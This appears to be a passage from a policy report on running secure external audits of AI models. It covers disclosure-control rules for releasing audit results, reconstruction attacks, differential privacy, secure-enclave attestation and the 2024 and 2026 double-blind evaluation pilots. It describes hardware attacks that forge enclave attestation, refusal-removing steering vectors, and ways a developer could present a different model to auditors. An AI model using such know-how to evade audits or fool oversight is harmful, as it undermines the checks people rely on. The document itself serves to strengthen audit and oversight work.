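A single audit job can use little compute. The four-and-a-half-minute test of the trillion-parameter model ran on 16 H100 chips, so it used a little over one hour of one chip's time. Exploratory research can use much more. To train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, another very large model, the company Goodfire recorded one layer's activations for three billion tokens. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that the compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes. Recording them would have taken about a year at 100 tokens per second, but less than two days at 20,000.

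The existing systems mostly rely on public and charitable money. Countries and institutions contribute to LIS, which also charges some individual users but not students. Research funders, charities and NHS England pay for OpenSAFELY, and the US National Science Foundation supports NDIF. Researchers who use these systems don't study the funders in the way that auditors study a developer.

Developers own the computers that hold their models, so they will probably have to provide the computing power for an audit even if someone else pays. They could stall an unwelcome audit by putting its jobs at the back of the queue. Before the audit starts, the developer should therefore agree in writing to a fixed amount of computing time and a maximum wait per job.

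## Which results may leave the secure environment?

Whether an auditor works at a terminal in the developer's building or sends code from elsewhere, someone has to decide which results may leave. Statistical offices face the same decision whenever a researcher wants to publish a table. Their rules, known as disclosure control, are meant to prevent a result that looks harmless from exposing a person or a company. Some of these rules also work for results from inside an AI model, though statisticians didn't design them to protect model weights.

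### How a table can expose someone

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of people behind every figure. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, gives the example of an imaginary street survey in Cardiff about Welsh independence:

| | For | Against | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks Welsh | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| Does not speak Welsh | 1 | 12 | 6 |

Only one supporter of independence did not speak Welsh, and a neighbour might think they know who it was. Textbooks use a minimum count of three, which would hide only that figure. Most organizations now use five or ten to leave a margin for error, and a minimum of ten would hide four of the six figures. But hiding a figure doesn't help if readers can work it out. If the table also gives a total of 19 people who do not speak Welsh, readers can subtract the other two figures, 12 and 6, to get 1.

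Sums of money need another rule. Suppose 12 factories in a town have combined sales of £100 million. The largest sells £80 million, the second £14 million and the other ten £0.6million each. The total meets a minimum of ten contributors, but the owner of the second factory can subtract their own sales and learn that the largest sells at most £86 million. Dominance rules are meant to prevent this. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes software that by default flags a total if the top two contributors make up 90% of it, or if the rest together come to less than 10% of the largest. The town's total fails both tests, at 94% and 7.5%.

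Two results that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. In another of Ritchie's examples, a researcher publishes the mean earnings of a village, then excludes the highest earner as an outlier and publishes the mean again.

| Who is included | People | Mean earnings | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16 | £49,125 | £786,000 |
| Everyone except the highest earner | 15 | £32,400 | £486,000 |
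| Difference | 1 | £300,000 | £300,000 |

Two means of earnings can each meet a minimum group size of ten and still reveal one person's earnings exactly when combined. Statisticians call this differencing, and a checker who judges each result separately will miss it.

### Fixed rules or judgement?

Under rules-based checking, a result that breaks a rule stays in the secure environment. This is quick and predictable, but a rule can't take account of context. Preen and colleagues give the example of zeros in a table. A zero can reveal that nobody in a region earns above some amount, which may be confidential, but it reveals nothing if it shows that nobody born without a certain organ developed cancer of that organ.

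In principles-based checking, the same rules are a starting point. A researcher can ask for an exception by showing that the result exposes nobody, that it is important and that the case is unusual. The checker makes the final decision, and both researcher and checker need training. *Quantitative Data*, an online guide for output checkers, says that fixed rules work well for official statistics and for remote services such as LISSY, while research environments more often rely on principles.

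Under either approach, individual records stay inside and regression coefficients can usually leave. Each coefficient depends on all the records together, so it rarely reveals anything about one person. Ritchie recommends checking that there are at least ten more observations than coefficients, and that the regression is not equivalent to a table. For example, a regression of the villagers' earnings on a single yes-or-no variable, "is the highest earner", has 16 observations and two coefficients, so it passes the first check. But it fails the second, because it is equivalent to a table of average earnings for two groups, one of which contains only the highest earner. The coefficients, £32,400 and £267,600, add up to that person's earnings of £300,000.

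Ritchie sorts statistics into 14 groups by risk, classing six as safe, six as unsafe and two as undecided. He advises checkers to release a result unless they can describe a plausible chain of events that would expose someone. Nobody can prove that exposure is impossible, so a checker who demanded proof would never release anything.

Human checking is slow, and a shortage of trained staff has held back the growth of UK research environments. SACRO, the software that Preen and colleagues describe, automates part of the checking. When a researcher types "acro" before the usual command for a table or regression, the software produces the result, shows which parts failed which tests, and can hide those parts or record a request for an exception. A human checker then reviews the report and decides whether to release the result. A "pass" means only that the result met the minimum tests. The version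 they describe does not compare one table with another, so both of the village's means would pass.

### Too many accurate answers

Suppose a database records whether Ann, Bob and Cal have an illness, but only gives out the number of cases in a pair. Ann and Bob have one case between them, Bob and Cal have one, and Ann and Cal have two. Anyone with these counts can work out that Ann and Cal are ill and Bob is not, even though no query was about a single person.

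Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that this can work on large databases even when the answers are inexact. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two versions of the attack. In both, the attacker knows who the *n* people in a database are but not the answer to one yes-or-no question about each of them. The attacker asks how many people in various groups have a "yes".

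In the first version, the attacker asks about every possible group. Even if each count is off by up to 5% of *n*, the number of people in the database, the attacker can recover at least 80% of the answers. But this takes 2^*n* questions, which is more than 10^30 for only 100 people. The second version is practical because the number of questions grows only in proportion to *n*, but it needs more accurate counts, with errors well below √*n*. In a database of 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, so the errors would have to be much less than 1% of *n*.

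Larger errors stop the second attack but do not guarantee privacy. If an office answered every question using a random half of its records, an attacker could not recover most of the database, but might still learn everything about the people in that half.

The US Census Bureau used its own 2010 census to test whether published statistics could reveal individual records. It had released individual records only as a sample, without identifying any area of fewer than 100,000 people. But it had also published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for blocks that can have a single resident. The Bureau had swapped some households' locations beforehand and assumed that adding people up in tables would protect them further. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild records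 of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. With ages grouped into 38 bands, an attacker could confirm from published data alone that the rebuilt records for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, exactly matched the Bureau's swapped file.

To identify someone from a rebuilt record, an attacker must also match it to a name in another source, as *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out. Critics argued that the results were no better than guessing. Abowd and colleagues' best answer concerns 3.4 million people in the perfectly rebuilt blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the most common combination would have been wrong every time.

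### Differential privacy and its budget

For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ by one person. A method M for producing results is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.11, so including a person makes any result at most about 11% more likely. An office can achieve this for a count by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is ten people here.

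The epsilon values for separate results add up, so epsilon also works as a budget. Ten counts at 0.1 each use a total of 1. To publish 100 counts within the same total, an office could use only 0.01 for each, and the average noise would rise to 100 people. The total quantifies the risk that Dinur and Nissim identified.

This protection makes the figures less accurate. An error of ten people hardly matters in a city of 100,000, but it ruins the count for a block of 20. Critics of the 2020 census complained about such errors in figures for small places. Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked or had worked for the Census Bureau, reply that the alternatives would either have failed to protect people or done more damage to the data used to draw voting districts.

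In June 2026, the Commerce Department banned the US Census Bureau from adding noise to its published statistics. The Bureau must instead publish less detailed figures or withhold them, according to the state budget office North Carolina OSBM (2026). The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the Bureau interprets the ban as covering both differential privacy and swapping. By August, the order had indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a major source of local data, according to the Association of Public Data Users (2026).

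### May a trained model leave?

Research environments also have to decide whether to release machine-learning models trained on confidential records. These decisions are their closest precedent for AI audits, although the aim is to protect the training data rather than the model.

*Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues) explains why a trained model may be less safe to release than a large regression, even though the two look similar. A model can have millions of parameters, too many for anyone to check by eye. Some types, such as support vector machines, store some of their training records in the model file. Others fit unusual records so closely that an attacker can detect them. For example, if a model gives one patient a 99% probability of having had a stroke but gives similar patients only 80%, the first patient was probably in the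 training data. Working this out is called membership inference, and it can be harmful in itself if everyone in the data has the same embarrassing illness.

GRAIMATTER, an eight-month UK project, drew up recommendations for research environments. Its public summary, *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), advises staff to attack a model before they release it, using records that the researcher kept out of training for comparison. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software that runs such attacks. GRAIMATTER found no score that would count as safe for every model, so an expert has to interpret the results. Alternatively, the environment can keep the model and let outsiders query it, much as AI developers do with their closed models.

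Operators of secure environments still disagree about how cautious to be. UK LLC, which holds data from long-term health studies, lets researchers bring models in but does not let any model out, whatever its type or purpose. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes tiers of checks based on how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) concludes that membership inference is unlikely to reveal sensitive information from models that do not fit their training data too closely. That is a good argument against a total ban on releasing small predictive models. It is weaker for large language models, which can memorize and repeat passages of text and which the review leaves for future work.

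### Which results could an auditor take away?

The following table is a proposal for audits of AI models. It is an inference from the statistical rules and not established practice, and its thresholds are only starting points.

| Result | Closest statistical case | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Test statistic | Release to two decimal places if it rests on at least ten lies and ten honest replies |
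| Probe's coefficients | Regression coefficients | Release if there were at least ten more training replies than coefficients; otherwise keep on the server |
| Feature description with example texts | Summary that quotes individual records | Read the description before release; release only texts that are public or came from the auditor |
| Steering vector | Trained model with a harmful use | Keep on the server and release measurements of its effect |
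| Raw activations | Individual records | Do not release |

The probe from the remote audit job described earlier would fail the rule for coefficients, because it has 8,193 numbers and was trained on only 1,200 replies. This is sensible, since a probe fitted to so few replies is often just a weighted mixture of their activations. If the auditor first compressed each reply's activations to 256 numbers, as Goyal and colleagues did, the probe would have 257 numbers and pass easily.

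A file containing a support vector machine probe could include raw activations from the training replies, so the checker should accept only a plain list of coefficients. A simpler probe, which subtracts one group's average activations from another's, amounts to a table of means. If it is built from one lie and one honest reply, it is one raw list of activations minus another, so the checker should also require at least ten replies in each group.

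Auditors usually explain a feature, such as a pattern that appears when a text contains a legal threat, with a short description and the texts that activate it most strongly. If those texts are users' conversations, the checker should treat them as confidential records. An AI-written description might quote the conversations, so a person needs to read it.

A steering vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests would be useful to anyone who later stole the weights. The auditor can run most tests without taking it out of the secure environment, by telling the server to apply "vector 12" and measuring what changes.

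### Keeping a running total

Suppose a server refuses to release raw activations but will release averages. An auditor asks for a layer's average activations over 20 replies, then over the first 19. For one activation, the averages are 0.50 and 0.40, so the totals are 10.0 and 7.6, and the value for the twentieth reply must be 2.4. The same two requests reveal the twentieth reply's values for every other activation in that layer. To prevent this, the system has to compare each request with earlier ones and refuse it if the two sets of texts differ by fewer than ten replies. It also has to check combinations of several requests, which is harder.

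Lists of activations from both sides of a linear step can reveal its weights without taking up much space, so a limit on bytes would not be enough. Averaging the lists would not prevent this, because a linear step's average output equals its output for the average input.

The system should therefore keep a running total of the lists released from each layer, as well as the bytes. It could cap the lists at, say, 5% of the hidden width, or about 410 for a model with a width of 8,192. The total should cover all auditors, since they could pool their results or a thief could steal from several of them. Each auditor would need a reserved share so that the first could not use up the whole allowance.

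The total released should not reset each year, because results cannot be taken back once they leave the secure environment. It should reset only for a model with new weights. Results from a slightly fine-tuned version should count toward the original model's total, because most of the version's weights will have barely changed.

### What differential privacy cannot protect

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes differential privacy among the safeguards for outside tests of AI models. It could protect the conversations used in an audit, because an average over thousands of users need not depend much on any one of them. However, developers can't protect their weights just by setting epsilon, the privacy parameter.

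No established method gives a model's weights the kind of guarantee that differential privacy gives a person. Differential privacy limits how much the results can depend on any one record. If the whole model counts as one record, the results will hardly change when the developer swaps in a different model, which makes the audit worthless. If each weight counts as a record, its exact value is hidden, but a thief might still get a working copy, because a model can work well with imprecise weights.

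Developers could follow GRAIMATTER's approach and test what an attacker could do. They would give a team everything that auditors had taken out of the secure environment and ask it to reconstruct part of the model. If the team succeeded, the limits would be too loose. Failure would be weaker evidence that the limits were tight enough, since a more skilled team might later succeed with the same material.

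Output checking also relies on trust that may be missing from an audit. Ritchie assumes that leaks come from mistakes or poor statistics, because only vetted researchers can use the environment. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues add that most researchers can already see the data and so gain little by hiding it in a result. Researchers who send code without seeing the data do have a reason to try, although checkers can spot the odd calculations required. An auditor who cannot see the weights is in the same position, and the weights of a leading model are worth far more than most survey records. It is reasonable to release an AUROC unless someone can describe a plausible danger, but auditors should have to show that releasing activations or gradients is safe.

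### Who should be the checker?

The developer knows best which results could expose its model, but it might also block an unwelcome finding by calling it a leak. Principles-based checking would make such blocking easier, because it lets the checker weigh a result's importance and refuse an exception. A developer that checks results itself should therefore have to follow fixed rules, even though these will sometimes block harmless results, and only an independent checker should have discretion.

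Much of the conflict disappears if the checker does not need to see the result. Ritchie classifies statistics by their mathematical form, not by what they show about the data. An AUROC of 0.51 reveals as little about the weights as one of 0.91, though one of them might embarrass the developer. The developer can therefore approve the form of a result before the job runs, for example "one AUROC, to two decimal places, from at least 200 replies". Software can then confirm that the result has that form and send it straight to the auditor.

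This would not work for feature descriptions, example texts or the auditor's written conclusions, because someone has to read them. An independent checker would be best, but would need to understand machine learning and see some of the developer's secrets. GRAIMATTER warns that checking trained models requires substantial experience and will cost more than ordinary output checking. Few people outside the AI companies have that experience, and some of those who do are auditors themselves. An independent body could employ a small team to check results for several developers, and ban team members from working for any of those developers for some time afterwards.

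Whoever checks results before release should have to name the rule behind each refusal. The auditor should be free to publish how many results were refused and of what type, even when the results themselves must stay secret. Readers could then tell a clean audit from one in which the developer withheld half the findings.

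## Can a secure enclave keep both sides' secrets?

If an audit runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read the auditor's questions. A secure enclave could prevent this, because even the machine's operator cannot read the enclave's memory. The developer puts in the weights, the auditor puts in the tests, and only the agreed results come out. This would address the "mutual privacy problem" that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

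Test questions can leak without anyone being dishonest, for instance when an engineer adds old server logs to a new training set. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that tested 31 models and found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half. Running the model on the auditor's own computers would prevent such leaks, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

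### From a chip to a signed report

An enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers to sign messages, and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so an outsider can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in working memory, using a new key that it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A technician who copied the memory or the disk would get scrambled data. Large AI models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 was the first to support this kind of protection, called confidential computing.

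Encryption stops the machine's operator from reading data inside the enclave, but the software running there can still read all of it. The auditor and the developer therefore need to know exactly which software is running before they send any secrets.

Both sides can check what software an enclave is running with hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will run the audit. If someone has altered the operating system, its hash will be different.

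The chip then signs the list of hashes in an attestation report. The report includes two other items:

- a public key that the enclave has just created, so that the auditor can encrypt the tests in a way that only this enclave can undo
- a random number that the auditor has just supplied, which proves that nobody is replaying an old report

A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the same file, with the same hash. An auditor without the time to do this can rely on someone else's result. If an operator swaps in a different program, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the original and publishing its hash. The auditor sends the tests only if every hash matches, and the developer makes the same check before sending the weights.

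The enclave's operating system also has no remote login, keyboard or screen, because an administrator who could log in remotely might change the program after the chip had signed its hash. Programs in the enclave can send out only what the parties have agreed to.

Two millionaires could use such an enclave to learn who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both would check that it runs a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. They would then send in their balances.

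### When the code is secret too

Both millionaires can read the whole program, but an audit may need code that one side wants to hide. The code that runs a model can reveal its architecture, and the auditor's grading code can reveal what the auditor is testing for.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact the sensitive parts of its code. Software then confirms that the redacted parts call only functions on an agreed list, which includes operations such as adding or multiplying matrices but excludes sending data over a network. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the developer's hidden code is not sending the test questions back to the developer, even without knowing how the model works.

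The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor gathers the tests and the grading code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side requests a signed attestation report.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the tests to practise on.
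5. Each side uploads its secret files and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each side reads the other's redacted code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts use only permitted functions, and approves the job.
7. The enclave runs the job and releases the result to one or both sides, as agreed.

This check restricts where hidden code can send data, but it does not show what the code calculates. For example, the developer's hidden code could disguise a test question as part of a result that the developer will receive. The two sides still need rules for results, and sending the replies only to the auditor would be safer.

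### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried out an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret tests. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the uploads and approvals.

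The pilot process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time writing the job together and approving it. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would not accept for a closed model. Neither side had a real secret to lose, so the pilot tested only the procedure.

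Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a pilot with real secrets on August 27, 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from 2025. Two organizations tested it with secret prompts:

- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them.
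- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and the evaluators did not see the weights.

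The pilot covered the model's answers but not its internals. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so readers cannot learn how safely Gemini behaved or whether it did worse on secret prompts than on public ones. They say the enclave slows computation by less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, and they give no timings of their own.

They also acknowledge three gaps in the protection:

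- **Uninspected code:** Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI could not inspect all of this code, and the list of permitted functions did not cover all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **Builds that outsiders cannot reproduce:** Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated how Google builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.
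- **Google's role in attestation:** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more because Google was both the developer and the cloud operator. In theory, an enclave protects its users unless the operator and the chip manufacturer collude, but here Google also vouched for the enclave. The pilot probably gave good protection against accidental leaks, which are a common problem, but an auditor who thought Google might deliberately cheat would have had much less reason to rely on the enclave.

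Even with these gaps, the arrangement protected the benchmark better than sending the prompts through Google's ordinary interface would have. If the prompts stayed secret, MLCommons can reuse them. A future version could publish signed results that users could check against the model they are using, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes.

### Opening the internals inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave for auditors who need to see inside a model. The design builds on the work of Tlaie and Farrell. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for the enclave company Tinfoil, write that the enclave would let auditors record activations, steer the model, calculate gradients with respect to the input, and analyse "expert routing".

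Some models divide certain layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In expert routing, a small part of the model called the router chooses which ones. An auditor could check, for example, whether questions about making weapons activate experts that other chemistry questions rarely use. If so, the auditor could investigate what those experts do.

The design also restricts and monitors everything that leaves the enclave, to protect the weights. But a developer who inspected the model's replies could guess the auditor's questions, so the tests would no longer be secret. Software inside the enclave could instead check that each result has a form both sides approved beforehand, and track the total amount of data that has left.

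Keeping the auditor's questions secret also makes misuse harder to spot. If the auditor steers a model to stop it refusing, the developer cannot tell whether the auditor is measuring a danger or collecting instructions for a weapon. The 2026 pilot avoided most of this risk because customers could already use the same model. If an audit removes a model's refusals, a second AI model inside the enclave could grade the replies and release only the scores. The auditor would first need to test the grader on replies that people had graded.

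*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar design, with a standard interface for measuring internals, controlled exports, and three hosting arrangements that divide trust differently. It rates the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface has yet to be built and tested.

### What the protection costs in time

Pour Demain has tested part of its design using the UK AI Security Institute's vllm-lens. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips in Tinfoil's enclaves. *vLLM-Lens* explains that the tool works only on activations, so the test left out expert routing and input gradients.

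McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing added 6.7% to GLM-5.1's running time in normal use and 33.4% with vllm-lens. They also give timings in seconds, apparently for another, unnamed model.

| Setup | Seconds without protection | Seconds with protection | Added time | Added time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, CUDA Graphs on | 0.445 | 0.494 | 11% | 6.7% |
| CUDA Graphs off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 | 2.114 | 33% | Not given |
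| vllm-lens, CUDA Graphs off | 1.567 | 2.168 | 38% | 33.4% |

CUDA Graphs is an NVIDIA feature that reduces traffic between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU carries out hundreds of operations to produce one token, and the main processor normally sends an instruction for each. CUDA Graphs records the whole sequence once, then replays it with a single instruction per token.

The vllm-lens tool relies on hooks, small pieces of Python code that run as the model finishes each layer and copy out that layer's activations. A CUDA Graphs replay repeats only the recorded GPU operations and skips the Python code, so vllm-lens has to switch CUDA Graphs off for the hooks to run.

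Running a model without CUDA Graphs increases the overhead of confidential computing, which comes mainly from traffic between the GPU and the main processor. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed, but everything that passes between the two chips must be encrypted. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the encrypted data also passes through a "bounce buffer" on the way. The delay per message is small, but without CUDA Graphs there are hundreds of messages per token.

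The timings support this explanation. Protection added about 0.05 seconds with CUDA Graphs on and about 0.53 seconds with CUDA Graphs off, even without vllm-lens. The hooks raised the latter figure only slightly, to 0.60 seconds.

The percentages do not include the larger slowdown from switching off CUDA Graphs, which made the unnamed model 3.6 times slower before anyone turned on the protection. With both the hooks and the protection, the model took almost five times as long as in normal unprotected use. Most of the delay therefore comes from the way vllm-lens works. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off CUDA Graphs only for the layers that the auditor wants to read, but nobody had built this when they wrote.

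Tinfoil sells enclave hosting, so it has an interest in making the slowdown look small. Even so, a third more time is acceptable for many audits. The lie-detection test that took vllm-lens four and a half minutes on a trillion-parameter model would take six in an enclave. The tool's own slowdown, which occurs on any server with or without an enclave, matters more in long searches.

### Whom each side still has to trust

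Both sides have to trust the chip manufacturers. The lowest layers of an enclave's software are closed-source, so outsiders cannot rebuild them to check their hashes. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because users already depend on the manufacturer to vouch for the chip's signature. Every customer also gets the same low-level software, so an operator cannot use a special version against one auditor.

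Census Labs, a security company, tested early versions of the kind of Google machine used in the 2026 pilot. The basic attestation process worked, but it depended on firmware that nobody outside the manufacturers could verify. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. Attestation identifies the software, but someone still has to examine it for faults.

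Physical access is a more immediate problem. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to the inside of a server could defeat its enclaves cheaply. KU Leuven reports that Battering RAM, an attack its researchers helped develop, used a device costing less than 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built for under $1,000 that worked on newer Intel and AMD servers. The team extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which let them make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check without using NVIDIA's protection.

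Forged attestation would be especially bad for an auditor, because all the hashes would match and the auditor would send every test question to a computer whose operator could read it.

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not meant to stop this kind of attack. Intel (2025) advised users to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and said that an encryption setting on its newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. After the later attack, Intel kept its position (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD said it planned no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

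Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last, because Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change how its existing processors encrypt memory. They describe two partial remedies. Users can require proof that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors they know are in safe hands.

Custody of the machine therefore matters in an audit. If the developer has it, the weights are no more exposed than before, but the auditor's secret questions are at risk from the developer. Giving the machine to the auditor puts the weights at risk. A neutral data centre would be fairer, although a developer may not want to send its weights there. The developer could instead keep the machine in a sealed case that records any attempt to open it, and let the auditor inspect the seals before and after the tests.

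Some attacks do not require opening the server. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, in which a server's operator recovered users' prompts to language models running inside an Intel enclave. The reconstructions were over 90% similar to the originals. The operator inferred the words from the program's pattern of memory use, without decrypting the memory. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), programmers can prevent this by following the company's guidance when they write software for the enclave. The 2026 pilot used the same type of enclave. Its prompts did not necessarily leak, but auditors should ask whether the software that reads their questions follows Intel's guidance.

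Manufacturers can fix some other flaws. Researchers at ETH Zurich found one that let a malicious operator read the memory of AMD enclaves and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD has issued firmware updates for the affected processors. An attestation report includes the firmware's security version, so an auditor can refuse to send anything to a machine whose firmware is out of date.

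France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that confidential computing is not enough to secure a whole system. It advises users to adopt the technology only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of development. That seems right for audits too. An enclave is a useful addition to contracts and physical security, particularly against accidental leaks, but it should not replace those protections.

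### Models that need several machines

The 2026 pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The eight H200s in Pour Demain's test have about 1.1 terabytes in total. The two-terabyte model from the earlier examples would need at least two such machines, which would have to prove their identities to each other and encrypt everything they exchanged.

Existing enclaves are typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Trask and colleagues name large clusters of enclaves as their next goal.

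The 2024 pilot's team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster might reveal proprietary information about a model, even if nobody could read the messages. Even within a single machine, secrecy can conflict with speed. NVIDIA offers a protected mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s that leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. A developer using this mode has even more reason to control who can open the server.

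### Contracts and code review

Trask and colleagues call legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, ahead of computing speed. In the GPT-2 rehearsal, participants spent nearly all the time on discussion and approval, even though the files were public and everyone was on the same call. With real secrets, each organization's lawyers and security staff also have to agree to the arrangement.

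Auditors who study internals would probably need more review than AVERI did, because they often write new code in response to what they find. As with remote execution, the two sides could save time by approving a standard set of functions in advance. Inside an enclave, this would also help keep the tests secret, because the auditor would not have to show the developer each new idea.

Trask and colleagues hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser. That would help people who read audit results, but the auditor should still see the full list of hashes and who verified them. In the 2026 pilot, for example, a lock icon would not have shown that Google checked the attestation.

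*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the secure auditing infrastructure now in place falls short of what is possible. Developers have a commercial reason to close part of this gap, since businesses also want to keep their prompts secret. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have published principles for keeping both the customer's data and the model secret when a model runs in an enclave. If developers build such systems for customers, auditors could use the same machines, and the two sides would need to negotiate only access to internals and rules for exports.

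## How can an auditor know it is examining the real model?

An enclave can show an auditor which software is running, but the auditor also needs to know that the weights belong to the model customers use. A developer could present a safer version for the audit, or send the auditor's job to the wrong version by accident. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that outside evaluators have no way to confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a model's output is not a reliable way to check this, even when the replies are good.

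### What a developer could change

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company could quietly save money on a model it sells: sending requests to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, cutting the reasoning short or reusing an old answer. In an audit, the company is instead tempted to give the auditor something better than customers get.

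| What could differ | Example | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The audited version has had extra safety training | A fingerprint of the weights, published before the audit, that matches both the audited model and the one on sale |
| Settings | The audited version has a stricter system prompt | Fingerprints of the prompt, filters and other settings |
| Activations | The developer sends activations from another input, or makes them up | Attestation or proof that covers the code that recorded them |
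| Results | The developer runs the audit ten times and reports the best run | A public log that lists every run before it starts |
| Later versions | An update changes the model's behaviour after the audit | A check of the fingerprint each time a customer uses the model |

Auditors cannot count on spotting a swapped model by studying the data they receive, since even probes with access to internals detected swaps unreliably in Goyal and colleagues' simulation.

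### Fixing the weights with a hash

The fingerprint in the table is a cryptographic commitment. In the simplest kind, the developer hashes the weight file and publishes the hash. Nobody knows how to find a second file with the same hash, so the developer cannot later pass off other weights as the committed ones.

The hash does not reveal the weights, because there are far too many possible files for anyone to try them all. But if a developer commits to something short, such as a system prompt, an outsider could hash thousands of likely prompts and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number, called a salt, to the prompt before hashing it and keeps the salt secret.

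A developer can also commit to a model in pieces, using a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose it divides the weights into 1,024 blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes these hashes in pairs to get 512, and repeats until one is left, which it publishes. To prove later that a particular block belongs to the model, the developer reveals the block and ten other hashes, and anyone can use them to recompute the published hash.

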